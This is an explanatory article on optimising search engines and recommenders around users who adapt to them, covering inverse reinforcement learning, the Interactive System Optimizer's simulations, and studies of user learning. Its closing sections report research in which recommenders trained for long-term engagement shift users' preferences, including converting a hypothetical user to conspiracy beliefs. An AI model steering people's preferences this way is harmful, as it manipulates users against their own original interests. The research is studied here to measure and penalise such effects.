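# Optimising a system around a user who adapts to it: convergence, plateaus and loss of trajectory diversity

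## The setting: a system that is re-optimised and a user who learns it

The operators of search engines, recommender systems and chatbots record what users do, infer from the records what users want, and adjust the system to fit. Users then learn how the adjusted system responds and change their habits, so the next set of records shows different behaviour. A round is one pass through this loop, from recording behaviour to users adapting.

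A child who searches for "panda" will most likely click on a picture, while an adult may prefer the Wikipedia article (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*). Suppose a search site answers the query with a mixed page of pictures and links, and its log shows that 60 per cent of people go on to the article and 40 per cent to the pictures. The designers change the site so that the query opens the article directly, with a link from there to the pictures. This saves article readers a step. Everyone else still needs two steps to reach the pictures, until they discover that typing "panda pictures" opens them at once. The designers then tune the site again on the new log, in which nearly everyone who types only "panda" reads the article.

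Real search engines use records of this kind. In its remedies opinion in the Google antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described click-and-query data as raw material Google uses to improve search. The data include which link a person clicks, how long the pointer hovers and how quickly the person comes back. Google trains Navboost, a ranking component that amounts to a giant table of past queries and clicks, on 13 months of data from users worldwide, and it retrains newer ranking models on fresh data. A 13-month window mixes data from different rounds. If traffic is steady, only about a thirteenth of the data comes from people using the new version a month after a change to the site.

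How users adapt to the system is harder to document. Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, said that queries are growing longer because people are finding out that search can answer more complex questions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says A New Wave Of AI Users Is Transforming Search*. Eadicicco (2026), in *AI is changing the internet forever. Here’s how*, reported that Google has also enlarged its search box to fit longer text. She cites figures from the marketing firm Semrush showing that the share of searches with 11 words or more rose from 3.27 to 5.37 per cent, though the median query still has three words. People also bring to Google the habits they form with ChatGPT, so some of the learning happens outside Google. Google's most repeated figure is that queries in its conversational AI Mode are three times as long as ordinary ones. This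 is weak evidence that anyone has changed because, as Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Ads Decoded Explores How AI Is Changing Search Behavior* (2026) notes, it does not show how much of the gap is due to different users or different search tasks.

### The interaction as a Markov decision process

The Markov decision process is the standard model for someone who takes a series of actions in an environment that responds partly by chance. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) applies the model to interactive systems, with the user as the one who acts.

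| Term | Meaning | In the "panda" search |
|---|---|---|
| State, $s$ | What the system currently presents | The start page, the mixed page, the article |
| Action, $a$ | What the user does there | Running a query, clicking a result, rewording the query |
| Transition rule, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ | The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | The chance that typing "panda" opens the mixed page, or the article |
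| Reward, $r(s)$ | What the user gains from reaching a state | 1 for the page the person wanted, 0 for the rest |
| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | A number up to 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards | With $\gamma = 0.9$, a page reached at step two counts for 0.81 |
| User policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$ | The probability that the user takes action $a$ in state $s$ | 0.6 for the article and 0.4 for the pictures, on the mixed page |
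| Trajectory | The recorded states and actions of one session | Start page, "panda", mixed page, click, article |

The designer changes the transition rule, but only within limits. A travel site, for example, cannot jump from a first query to a finished hotel booking, because the customer has to enter payment details first. The designer cannot see the reward, and the user's choices are the only evidence of it in a trajectory. Real trajectories are longer than the one in the table. *Query Chains*, a paper on learning to rank results from search logs, cites earlier findings that people rarely find what they need with a single query.

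The policy in the table pools users who always click the article with users who always click the pictures, so it does not describe any particular user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming users behave roughly alike, as if one person had produced the whole log.

Two further quantities describe a whole body of sessions. The occupancy measure gives how often users visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted:

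$$\rho(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{P}(S_t = s, A_t = a).$$

Summing the occupancy measure over actions gives a figure for each page. In the original version of the panda site, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the start page has an occupancy of 1, the mixed page 0.9, the article $0.81 \times 0.6 = 0.486$ and the pictures 0.324. The user's expected discounted reward is the sum over states of each state's reward times its occupancy. Everyone on the original site reaches the page they wanted at step two, so the average discounted reward is 0.81. After the redesign, article readers get 0.9 and the others still get 0.81, which gives an average of 0.864. Once the others have learned to type "panda pictures", the average is 0.9. The redesign by itself produced 0.054 of the total gain of 0.09, and the users' learning produced the remaining 0.036. An operator who compared only the first average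 with the last would credit the whole gain to the redesign.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For trajectories $\zeta$ that occur with probability $p(\zeta)$, it is

$$H = -\sum_{\zeta} p(\zeta) \log_2 p(\zeta).$$

Trajectory diversity is the degree to which users' recorded paths differ from one another, and entropy is one common measure of it. With two kinds of session, a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits. If every session is the same, the entropy is zero.

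### Each side is the other's environment

In all of these definitions, the user acts and the site responds. One can also describe the same session with the site acting and the user responding. A state is then the displayed page together with what the user has just done on it, such as the start page and the query "panda". An action is the site's choice of the next page, and the user responds to that page with a new click. The user's policy now serves as the transition rule, and the former transition rule becomes the site's policy.

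Earlier work on reinforcement learning for search and dialogue mostly described the interaction only from the site's side, and designers usually had to specify the reward by hand. *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Interactive System Optimizer, an algorithm built on alternating between the two descriptions. It uses the user's description to infer the reward and the site's to improve the transition rule.

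The swap also shows why one round is rarely enough. Designers improve the site as if the user's policy will stay as it was in the last log, while the user learns the site as if its behaviour won't change, so each changes the problem the other is solving.

Here, optimising a system "against" a user means fitting it to that user's behaviour, as an engineer tunes a program against a test set. The word doesn't imply hostility. The system's objective may match the user's aims entirely or hardly at all.

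### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy that earns the most of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour and a model of how the system responds to search for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. If people on the mixed page keep passing over an article at the top to reach a picture further down, a reward that ranks pictures above articles explains the log better than the reverse. This inference assumes that users at least approximately pursue their own interests, because otherwise their behaviour would not be evidence of what those interests are.

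Designers use the method because users seldom say how satisfied they are, whereas logs of trajectories already exist. Other methods learn a reward from explicit human feedback, but they need a lot of it, and most people close a search page or a digital assistant without rating it. Designers usually write their own measure instead, such as clicks or the relevance of results. Li and colleagues object that such measures take expert knowledge to build, cost money to maintain and transfer poorly from one task to another.

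Li and colleagues tried the idea in a 2017 paper, using 4,694 logged sessions from visitors to an archaeological museum, split into children and adults. The method returned a weight for each exhibit topic. Food had the highest weight in both groups and architecture the lowest. The children's weights were higher than the adults' on seven of the eight topics, so a higher weight on any one topic is weak evidence that children are especially interested in it. Li and colleagues took the children's higher weight on death (0.65 against 0.13) as a sign that children are curious about frightening things, but death ranked sixth for children and seventh for adults. Army exhibits are better evidence of a real difference, ranking fourth for adults and seventh for children. The experiment was preliminary, and its main use here is to show that the method produces a list of weights that someone still has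 to interpret.

In the 2020 version, Li and colleagues add the assumption that people who continue to interact are getting something out of it. This is often true, but the assumption doesn't quite fit search, where a person may also continue because they haven't found anything yet.

### Shared, proxy and separate objectives

In the site's description of the session, something has to fill the place of the reward, and the mathematics works with any choice.

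The system's objective can be the user's own reward. Li and colleagues state that a system and its users always have the same goal, the best experience for the user in completing the task. This is an assumption about operators, and it is built into their simulations. If both sides do maximise the same quantity, an improvement by either one, with the other held fixed, is an improvement for both. In practice the designers have only an estimate of the user's reward, so even a system built on this assumption optimises that estimate.

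Such a stand-in is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designers expect to move with what users want. For example, Google's data scientists count "manual refinements" to a query as a penalty, because they take the added words as a sign that Google missed what the person wanted. Shivani Mohan, a Google vice president, explained this in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* (2026), but she reads follow-up questions as fresh curiosity. Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares First AI Mode Usage Data After One Year* (2026) cites Google data in which follow-up questions in AI Mode rose by over 40 per cent monthly in the United States. Refinements and follow-up questions both appear in the log as one more query. They differ in the person's intention, which the log records only indirectly.

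A 2008 experiment shows how such a proxy can miss poor results. Smith and Kantor, in *User Adaptation*, had 36 people search on twelve set topics and secretly gave some of them worse results for part of the session. People with consistently poor results sent more queries per minute, but people whose results were poor but erratic did not, so an operator watching the query rate would have noticed only the first failure. The number of good sources found did not differ significantly between the groups, so tracking it would have revealed neither failure. Outside the laboratory, worse results may even reduce the number of queries. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's ranking for over 18 years, maintains that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse. He was disputing claims made in litigation against his employer, but the point is plausible, and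 Smith and Kantor's volunteers had little chance to show this effect because their list of topics was fixed.

The system may also have an objective of its own, such as revenue. Search Engine Journal reported that Alphabet's chief business officer told investors AI Mode queries earn Google less than traditional searches do. An operator that tuned its search engine purely for revenue per query would therefore have an incentive to steer people back towards short commercial searches, even those better served by a long question. This example illustrates only the incentive, since Google has kept expanding AI Mode and is launching advertisements for follow-up queries. When the system's objective differs from the user's, users who adapt may undo the operator's gains, or the operator may gain at their expense.

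Under any of these objectives, three questions arise about the loop. The first is whether it settles or the system and user keep adjusting to each other. The second is whether, if it settles, the result is good. A system can be the best choice for the behaviour it has produced (a stable point) and still be worse than the best system available once users' responses are taken into account (an optimal point). The third is whether the data can still be used to infer what the user wants.

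On the panda site, the answer to the last question depends on how the picture-seekers adapt. If they learn to type "panda pictures", the 60–40 split remains but appears in the queries instead of the clicks. If they settle for the photograph at the top of the article, every session runs the same way, the entropy falls to zero, and the log looks the same as one from people who only ever wanted to read.

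## One complete loop: the Interactive System Optimizer

The Interactive System Optimizer (ISO) is a procedure for running this loop without asking users what they want. Li and colleagues have tried ISO only on simulated users. Because they know the simulated users' true reward, they can compare what the loop achieves with what it could have achieved.

### Estimating the reward from the log

ISO starts each round by estimating a reward for every state from a set of trajectories. It describes each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and takes the reward to be their weighted sum, $r(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. In the simplest case, every page has its own feature, so $\theta$ has one number per page.

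To find the weights, Li and colleagues use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. The method assumes that two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward:

$$\mathbb{P}(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \exp\Big(\sum_{t} \theta^\top \phi(S_t)\Big).$$

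$Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The method then picks the weights that maximise the probability of the recorded trajectories. In effect, it raises a page's weight while the page has more visits in the log than the formula predicts, and lowers it while the page has fewer.

On the original panda site, 60 per cent of sessions end on the article and 40 per cent on the pictures. Both kinds of session pass through the start page and the mixed page, so the weights of those two pages cancel, and under the formula the ratio of article sessions to picture sessions is $\exp(\theta_{\text{article}} - \theta_{\text{pictures}})$. The ratio in the log is 1.5, so the article's weight must be $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, higher than the pictures' weight. The log determines only this difference, since adding 10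 to both weights would leave every probability unchanged.

### Computing the new transition rule

ISO uses the estimated reward both as the target of the redesign and to predict what users will do. To make the prediction, it computes the policy that would suit someone who has the estimated reward and knows the current system, rather than taking the user policy directly from the log. An error in the estimated reward therefore distorts both the target and the prediction.

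ISO then switches from the user's decision process to the system's. In the system's process, a state is a pair $(s,a)$ of page and user action, and the system acts by choosing the next page, $s'$. This turns the search for a better transition rule into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Each pair has the reward of its page, $r(s)$, and the discount factor stays the same.

Solving the system's process means finding the best next page for every pair of page and user action. If $N(s,a)$ is the set of pages that the design permits after action $a$ on page $s$, the value of a pair satisfies

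$$V^+(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s' \in N(s,a)} \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, V^+(s',a').$$

Suppose the pictures on the panda site have a weight of 1, the article 1.41 and the other pages zero, with $\gamma = 0.9$. When someone types "panda" on the start page, sending them straight to the article is worth $0.9 \times 1.41 = 1.27$. Sending them to the mixed page is worth $0.81 \times (0.6 \times 1.41 + 0.4 \times 1) = 1.01$, so the query will now open the article.

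Only the restriction to permitted pages keeps the solution from sending people who click on the pictures to the article as well. If the design allowed that click to open the article, the solution would choose it because the article has a higher weight. The model defines an action only by the pages it can lead to, so it ignores that a real user who clicks on a picture is asking for that picture.

The solution becomes the new transition rule, and the next round begins once users have adjusted to it. Li and colleagues aim for the system with the highest value for people who have learned to use it as well as possible, $\max_T \max_\pi V_T^\pi$. A single round fits the system only to the users' old policy, so the rounds continue until neither the system nor the users change. *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Grotov and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the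 work, argued that this alternation must converge to a unique optimum because each of its two halves does so on its own. The 2020 version describes the same alternation without the proof.

### What the procedure assumes

Li and colleagues list seven assumptions, among them the shared goal of system and user and the steps that a designer cannot remove. Some further assumptions appear only in the way they set up the procedure and the simulations. The results depend most on these:

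- All users have roughly the same reward function. To serve different kinds of people, Li and colleagues suggest adding information about the user to the description of the state, which they have not tried.
- The reward never changes. The true reward stays fixed through every simulated run, so the model leaves out people who come to like something because the system keeps showing it to them.
- Users act nearly optimally, apart from some mistakes.
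- Users adapt fully between rounds. The simulated user computes a new policy for each new system before producing the next log.
- The first version of the system is already of some use, since people would otherwise leave before producing a log worth learning from.

The assumption that users adapt fully conflicts with advice in the same paper. Li and colleagues recommend gradual changes because people have difficulty following dramatic ones. But their algorithm, as written, does not limit the size of changes, although this does not hurt their simulated users. Each round installs the complete solution, however far it is from the system users have just learned.

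### Forty simulated systems

The main experiment is a simulation with 64 states and four actions. A randomly chosen quarter of the states have a reward of 1, and the rest have none. The simulated user keeps collecting rewards for the whole session of 30 to 40 steps, unlike someone looking for a panda article, who is finished once it appears. Each round produces 15,000 such trajectories.

The connection factor is the number of states that can follow a given action in a given state. With a factor of 2, the system can choose between two next states for each action, and with a factor of 32 it can choose among half of all the states. Li and colleagues draw the connections at random and then keep them fixed, so ISO can change the probability of each permitted step but cannot create a new one. They average the results over 40 random systems. Li's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Interactive Systems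 with Data-driven Objectives* (2020), contains the same experiment, and its graphs run to 120 rounds at factor 32 and to 90 rounds at factors 8 and 2.

"Optimal" users know the system and their own reward. The simulation computes their policy by soft value iteration, which favours the best action but leaves the others some probability. Some logs instead contain one of two types of error. In the adversarial type, 20 or 60 per cent of trajectories come from a policy that always takes the action an optimal user would be least likely to take. In the action-noise type, at every step each user has a 20 or 60 per cent chance of not taking the best action.

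For comparison, Li and colleagues also run the loop on scored logs, in which every trajectory has its exact total reward. Regressing the scores on the states visited recovers the true reward function exactly. Real operators have no such scores, so the scored runs show how well the loop would work if reward inference were perfect.

The table gives the expected discounted reward of an optimal user at the end of the run. Li and colleagues calculate it with the true reward, so errors in the estimated reward cannot make the system look better than it is.

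| Log | Factor 32 | Factor 8 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial system | 1.50 | 1.98 | 2.92 |
| Scored trajectories | 4.21 | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Unscored, optimal users | 2.45 | 4.04 | 3.86 |
| Unscored, 20% adversarial trajectories | 2.52 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Unscored, 60% adversarial trajectories | 1.92 | 3.41 | 3.71 |
| Unscored, 20% action noise | 2.40 | 4.06 | 3.90 |
| Unscored, 60% action noise | 1.96 | 3.83 | 3.72 |

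Li and colleagues also report each result as a percentage in a column headed as relative improvement, but this percentage is the final value divided by the initial one. The 164 per cent for optimal users at factor 32 is therefore a gain of about 64 per cent, and the 281 per cent for scored trajectories is a gain of 181 per cent. The corresponding column in the 2018 version gives the actual gain (136 per cent for a rise from 1.78 to 4.21), so the percentages in the two papers are not comparable.

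With scored trajectories, most of the improvement comes in the first few rounds, and at factors 8 and 2 the curve levels off after about 20. By then there is probably nothing left to improve, at least at factor 8. If every connection is equally likely, fewer than one state in 10,000 at factor 8 has no action that could lead to a reward, so a system that knows the reward can put the user on a rewarded state at nearly every step. The scored runs reach exactly 4.21 at factors 8 and 32, and also in the 2018 simulation, which had a different number of states, so 4.21 is most likely the ceiling. At factor 2, about one state in ten has no reward within one step, which would explain why the scored result there is slightly lower.

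The system improves less when the logs are unscored, because the reward is inferred imperfectly. At factor 8, optimal users bring the system 92 per cent of the way from its initial value to the result with scored logs. The share is 81 per cent at factor 2 and only 35 per cent at factor 32. At factor 32, the loop therefore ends far below a level that the same 40 systems can reach with scored logs.

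Li and colleagues conclude that high performance is harder to reach with more connections, because they allow more possible trajectories and make the reward harder to learn. The results at factor 32 fit this explanation, but with optimal users, factor 8 does better than factor 2 in both final value and share of the possible gain. The 2018 simulation fits even less well. It had 36 states, and any state could follow any action, yet unscored logs of optimal users raised the value from 1.78 to 3.95, which is 89 per cent of the gain with scores. The number of next states alone therefore cannot explain the poor result at factor 32. The two simulations also differed in the number of states, the length of the trajectories (20 to 30 steps in 2018), the size of the log (10,000 trajectories) and the number of rounds (200). The algorithm changed too: the 2018 version multiplies the user's response by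 the old transition probability, and the 2020 version does not. Any of these differences might contribute to the discrepancy, which Li and colleagues do not discuss.

### Users who make mistakes

Noise reduces the gain most where the inference is already weak. At factor 32, replacing 60 per cent of the trajectories with adversarial ones cuts the gain from 0.95 to 0.42. At factor 2, the same change cuts it only from 0.94 to 0.79. Each action at factor 2 has only two possible next states, so a system with even a poor estimate of the reward will often pick the better one. Li and colleagues write that the curves at factor 2 all reach the same value in the end. The unscored runs roughly do, finishing between 3.71 and 3.90, but the scored run finishes at 4.08.

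A small amount of noise sometimes goes with a better result. At factor 32, logs with 20 per cent adversarial trajectories led to 2.52, against 2.45 for purely optimal users. At factors 8 and 2, the best unscored result came from logs with 20 per cent action noise. The margins are between 0.02 and 0.07, and Li and colleagues did not test them for significance, since their tests only compare each final value with its own initial value. The result at factor 32 therefore suggests that 20 per cent adversarial trajectories do little harm, but it is not evidence that noise helps. Noise might help because noisy users visit more of the system, so their logs could contain more information about the reward.

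In the 2020 experiment, the system improved significantly at all three connection factors even though 60 per cent of the trajectories in the log were adversarial. This is surprising, because one would expect the majority to dominate the estimate and ISO to learn to steer people away from what they want. Li and colleagues found something like this in 2018, when they varied the share of adversarial trajectories and measured the system after one round. The system improved when the share was below about half and got worse above that. When every trajectory was adversarial, the value fell from 1.78 to 1.66 over 200 rounds, a change that was not statistically significant. The 2018 and 2020 results may differ partly because the 2018 threshold comes from the first round and the 2020 figures from the end of the run, but the 2020 paper does not address the question.

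### The remark that trajectories grow more alike

To explain the low values at factor 32, Li and colleagues add that when the connections between states impose too few constraints, the logged trajectories become more similar with each round, and most of them pass through the same states. They report that this makes the true reward harder to recover, that the estimate worsens each round, and that the system performs worse as a result. The mechanism is plausible, since a log contains little evidence about states that nobody visits.

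The 2020 paper reports neither trajectory diversity in any round, such as an entropy or a count of the states visited, nor the error in the estimated reward, so it has no measurements to support this remark. Li repeats the remark almost word for word in the thesis but adds no measurement, and the chapter has no appendix. The closest thing to evidence is a picture in the 2018 paper, which made the same remark first. It shows the true reward function of one simulated system beside the estimates after round 1 and round 200. Li and colleagues ran the loop with 100 reward functions but showed only this one for lack of space, and they don't report how far either estimate is from the true function. Both diversity and error would have been easy to compute, since the true reward and every trajectory were available in the simulation.

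The omission matters because the paper contains two explanations for the result at factor 32. One is that there are too many possible trajectories for the method to learn the reward properly at all. The other is that the trajectories people actually take become too similar for it to keep learning. Both could be true, but under the first the reward estimate should be poor from the first round, while under the second it should start out reasonably good and get worse. The published curves for factor 32 can't distinguish between them because they show the value of the system in each round, which could be low for either reason.

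A worse estimate does not necessarily produce a worse system. To keep a user supplied with rewards, ISO only has to identify one rewarded state among those that can follow each action, and it can be quite wrong about the rest. In the 2018 simulation, optimal users without scores had brought the system to 3.95 by round 200, the same round for which the picture is supposed to show a deteriorated estimate. So a decline in the estimate does not by itself explain why the loop got only 35 per cent of the possible gain at factor 32. The estimate may have declined much further there, or it may have declined before the system had become good.

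### A simulation with neural networks

In the 2020 paper, Li and colleagues also test ISO in a setting with too many states to list. Each state is a set of 50 numbers, the user has ten possible actions, and separate neural networks represent the user policy, the system and the reward. They replace maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with an adversarial variant, which can estimate rewards that are not simple weighted sums. It trains a reward network alongside a simulated policy, using 20,000 recorded trajectories as examples of real behaviour. Because training is slow, they ran only three rounds, on five initial systems.

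They also added a penalty for moving away from the initial system, equal to $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is meant to spare users a dramatic change. Because it measures distance from the initial system rather than from the previous round's system, it limits the total change but does not spread a large change over many small steps. With the true reward, the weakest penalty produced the largest gains.

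This experiment separates the two uses ISO makes of the estimated reward. Li and colleagues first gave the system the true reward and the true user policy, then replaced the reward with an estimate, and finally replaced the policy with an estimate too. When they wrote the true reward function by hand, the system improved in all three cases. Under the two weaker penalties, the true reward gave better results after two rounds than the estimated one. Under the strongest penalty it did not, and they suspect that the penalty disturbed training.

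The gains from estimated rewards were smaller when the true reward function was random, and in some runs the average return fell after the first round. Li and colleagues suggest that the initial system, which also behaves at random, produces uninformative trajectories. They expect real systems to do better, because operators test a search engine before releasing it and people's preferences have some pattern. Three rounds are too few to show whether the improvement levels off or the trajectories grow more alike.

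Every user in these experiments was a program that pursued a fixed reward and learned each new system before the next round began. Li and colleagues name other obstacles to using ISO on a real system, including the number of good trajectories it needs and the size of the system's decision process, in which every possible next page is a separate action. The optimizer is "more like a theoretical guideline", according to Li's thesis, which then uses dialogue systems for more realistic tests of inferred rewards.

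## How people respond when a system changes

When a system changes, a person may learn how it works and reach the same goal by a different route. In the decision process, this changes what the user believes about the transition rule. The simulated users of the Interactive System Optimizer could adapt only in this way, but real people may also act strategically, choosing clicks to influence what the system shows later. Their planning then extends beyond the current session to the transition rules of later rounds. They may also come to want different things, which changes the reward. An analyst can see from the log that the user policy has changed, but not which of these responses caused it.

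### Learning to use the new system

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of the benefit of a better system depends on users changing what they type. They recruited 2,059 people online in December 2023 and analysed results from 1,893. Each person saw a target picture and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts to reproduce it with an image generator. One group used OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and another used its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. A third group used DALL-E 3 with a language model, GPT-4, rewriting their prompts without their knowledge. The researchers scored how similar the generated images were to the target by comparing a neural network's numerical descriptions of both.

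People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer, and the gap grew with each attempt. Jahani and colleagues ran prompts from both groups through both models to find out what the longer prompts contributed. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3, so the better model alone accounts for 51 per cent of the gain. Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users scored a further 0.0079 higher on the same model, so the change in prompts accounts for 48 per cent (49 in the paper's abstract).

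This split depends on the order of the comparison. On DALL-E 2, prompts written by DALL-E 3 users did no better than those written by DALL-E 2 users (the difference was 0.0020, which could easily be chance). Someone who changed the prompts first and the model second would therefore credit nearly the whole gain to the model. The longer descriptions help only when the generator can follow them, so the 48 per cent is best read as the part of the gain that people would have missed if they had kept their old prompts. However, each participant used one model throughout, so nobody in the experiment went through an upgrade. People with years of habits from an older system might adapt more slowly than these newcomers did.

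GPT-4's hidden rewriting of prompts cut the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58 per cent. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which hurts when the task is to copy a particular picture but might help someone who just wants an attractive one. The better model helped weaker performers most, but Jahani and colleagues found no significant difference between weaker and stronger performers in how much they gained from adapting their prompts.

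Learning can go on for much longer than 25 minutes. Google's search advertising team studied "ads blindness", in which people become less inclined to click on advertisements, and its opposite, "ads sightedness". This slow change is hard to separate from the immediate effect of a new design. An ordinary A/B test gives version A to one random group and version B to another. After three months, the difference between the groups combines B's immediate effect with what people have learned from repeated exposure to it. The immediate effect also changes with the seasons and with other updates to the site, often by more than the learning the team wanted to measure.

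Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways around this. One is to give both groups the same version at the end of the test, so that any remaining difference in their clicks must come from what they saw earlier. This gives a result only after months. The other design therefore takes a new random set of people each day from a large pool that normally sees A, and shows them B for that day only. Comparing them with people who have had B all along measures each day what long exposure has changed.

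Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, put the same idea into a formula. For people who first met the new version in period $t_0+1$, the expected value of a measure such as clicks in period $t$ is

$$\mu_t = \alpha + \beta_t + \tau + \delta_{t-t_0}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the baseline, $\beta_t$ is the effect of period $t$ on everyone, $\tau$ is the immediate effect of the new version and $\delta$ is the learned effect, which is zero in a person's first period. Two groups that see the same version in the same period share the first three terms, so subtracting one group's average from the other's leaves only $\delta$.

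Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, in studies that usually lasted about three months. Each time, people's readiness to click moved towards a new level roughly exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly, and one learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), this readiness rose or fell with the relevance of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked and the quality of the pages behind them. Google later cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years.

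Both designs isolate everything that people carry over from past exposure, which could include a change in what they want. Learning is the most likely explanation here because the effect is linked to the quality of the advertisements, and people who have clicked on poor ones have good reason to expect others to be poor too.

Clicks can even rise at first when a change makes a system worse for its users. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on msn.com in which Microsoft replaced a button that led to Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent and clicks on the button next to it by 27 per cent, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because they expected their email, tried the neighbouring button as well, and stopped once they understood the change. Microsoft ended the test early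 to avoid annoying users.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose detecting such learning by comparing the gap between the two groups late in a test with the gap at the start. This avoids reshuffling people daily, but a seasonal change in the new design's effect would look like learning.

### Acting to steer later results

A listener may skip a song she likes because she expects that playing it will bring her twenty more like it. She already knows how to reach the song, and she still enjoys it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish this kind of user from a naive one, who responds to each recommended item $Z$ with the behaviour $B$ that has the highest immediate payoff, $U(Z,B)$. A strategic user has a belief $\mathcal{A}$ about how the recommender uses behaviour, and chooses a policy for the whole series of $T$ interactions:

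$$\pi^{\text{strat}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mathcal{A}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t,B_t)\Big].$$

With only one interaction, the two policies are the same. A naive user should therefore behave the same way whatever she hears about the recommender, and whether or not recommendations will follow.

Cen and colleagues tested both predictions with their own music player. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, each of whom listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random regardless of what people did, so differences between the groups could come only from the instructions. Half the participants read that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half read that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some people read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes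 and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read nothing new.

People who had read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. Promising people recommendations led them, on average, to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. These listeners apparently gave up some enjoyment to tell the player more about their taste.

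The effect of the promise is good evidence that people acted strategically, because each participant saw only one description of the study and could hardly have guessed what was being compared. The effect of the hints is more ambiguous. If people rate songs to steer their own recommendations, the hint about likes should have had the most effect on those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference of this kind. Some participants may have been cooperating with the study or following habits from other music services. Cen and colleagues argue that people did not only do as they were told, because the group that read about listening time gave 3.0 fewer ratings than the group without a hint, although its instructions did not mention ratings.

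In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use. This figure is rough, since Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions and the share varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear similar bands. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts so that a stray click won't affect their recommendations. Strategic behaviour can make a log either more or less informative about taste. Participants over 35 also responded to the promise of recommendations. The response was stronger among frequent users of music services, who gave 4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users.

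This complicates the usual way of judging a new recommender. If likes go up after its launch, people may be enjoying its choices more, or they may dislike them and be clicking "like" more often to correct them.

### Coming to want different things

Most evidence on how people's preferences change comes from simulations, because researchers can't read preferences directly from a log. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever the recommender makes easy to satisfy. They compared a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole series of interactions.

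The long-term recommender achieved more engagement than the short-term one, 7.49 against 5.71. But when Carroll and colleagues scored people's choices by the preferences they started with, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-term one got 1.99. The long-term recommender increased engagement by shifting people's tastes towards ones that were easier to serve. A version with a penalty for such shifts scored 5.28 for engagement and 6.21 by the original preferences.

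People's tastes also change without any recommender, so Carroll and colleagues used a second standard, the preferences that the same users would have developed if they had seen random items. They acknowledge that this is a crude substitute for life without a recommender. The long-term recommender did badly by this standard as well. However, Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable and therefore more valuable to the recommender. The experiment shows that long-term optimisation will exploit such an opportunity where one exists, but it can't show how often real platforms offer one.

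*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, deals with what a system should aim for when it can change the user's reward. It adds to the decision process a variable $\theta$ for the user's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's action $a_t$ now affects both the next page and the next state of mind, which occur together with probability $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$.

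The main example is Bob, who can become a conspiracy theorist if a system shows him conspiracy content. He rates this content at −100 at first and at 100 once converted. If the system maximises the sum of his ratings at the time he gives them, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so converting him gives a positive total whenever there are more than two steps. Recommenders that optimise long-term engagement have roughly this objective. Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$, would protect him from conversion, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would lead the system to keep him one.

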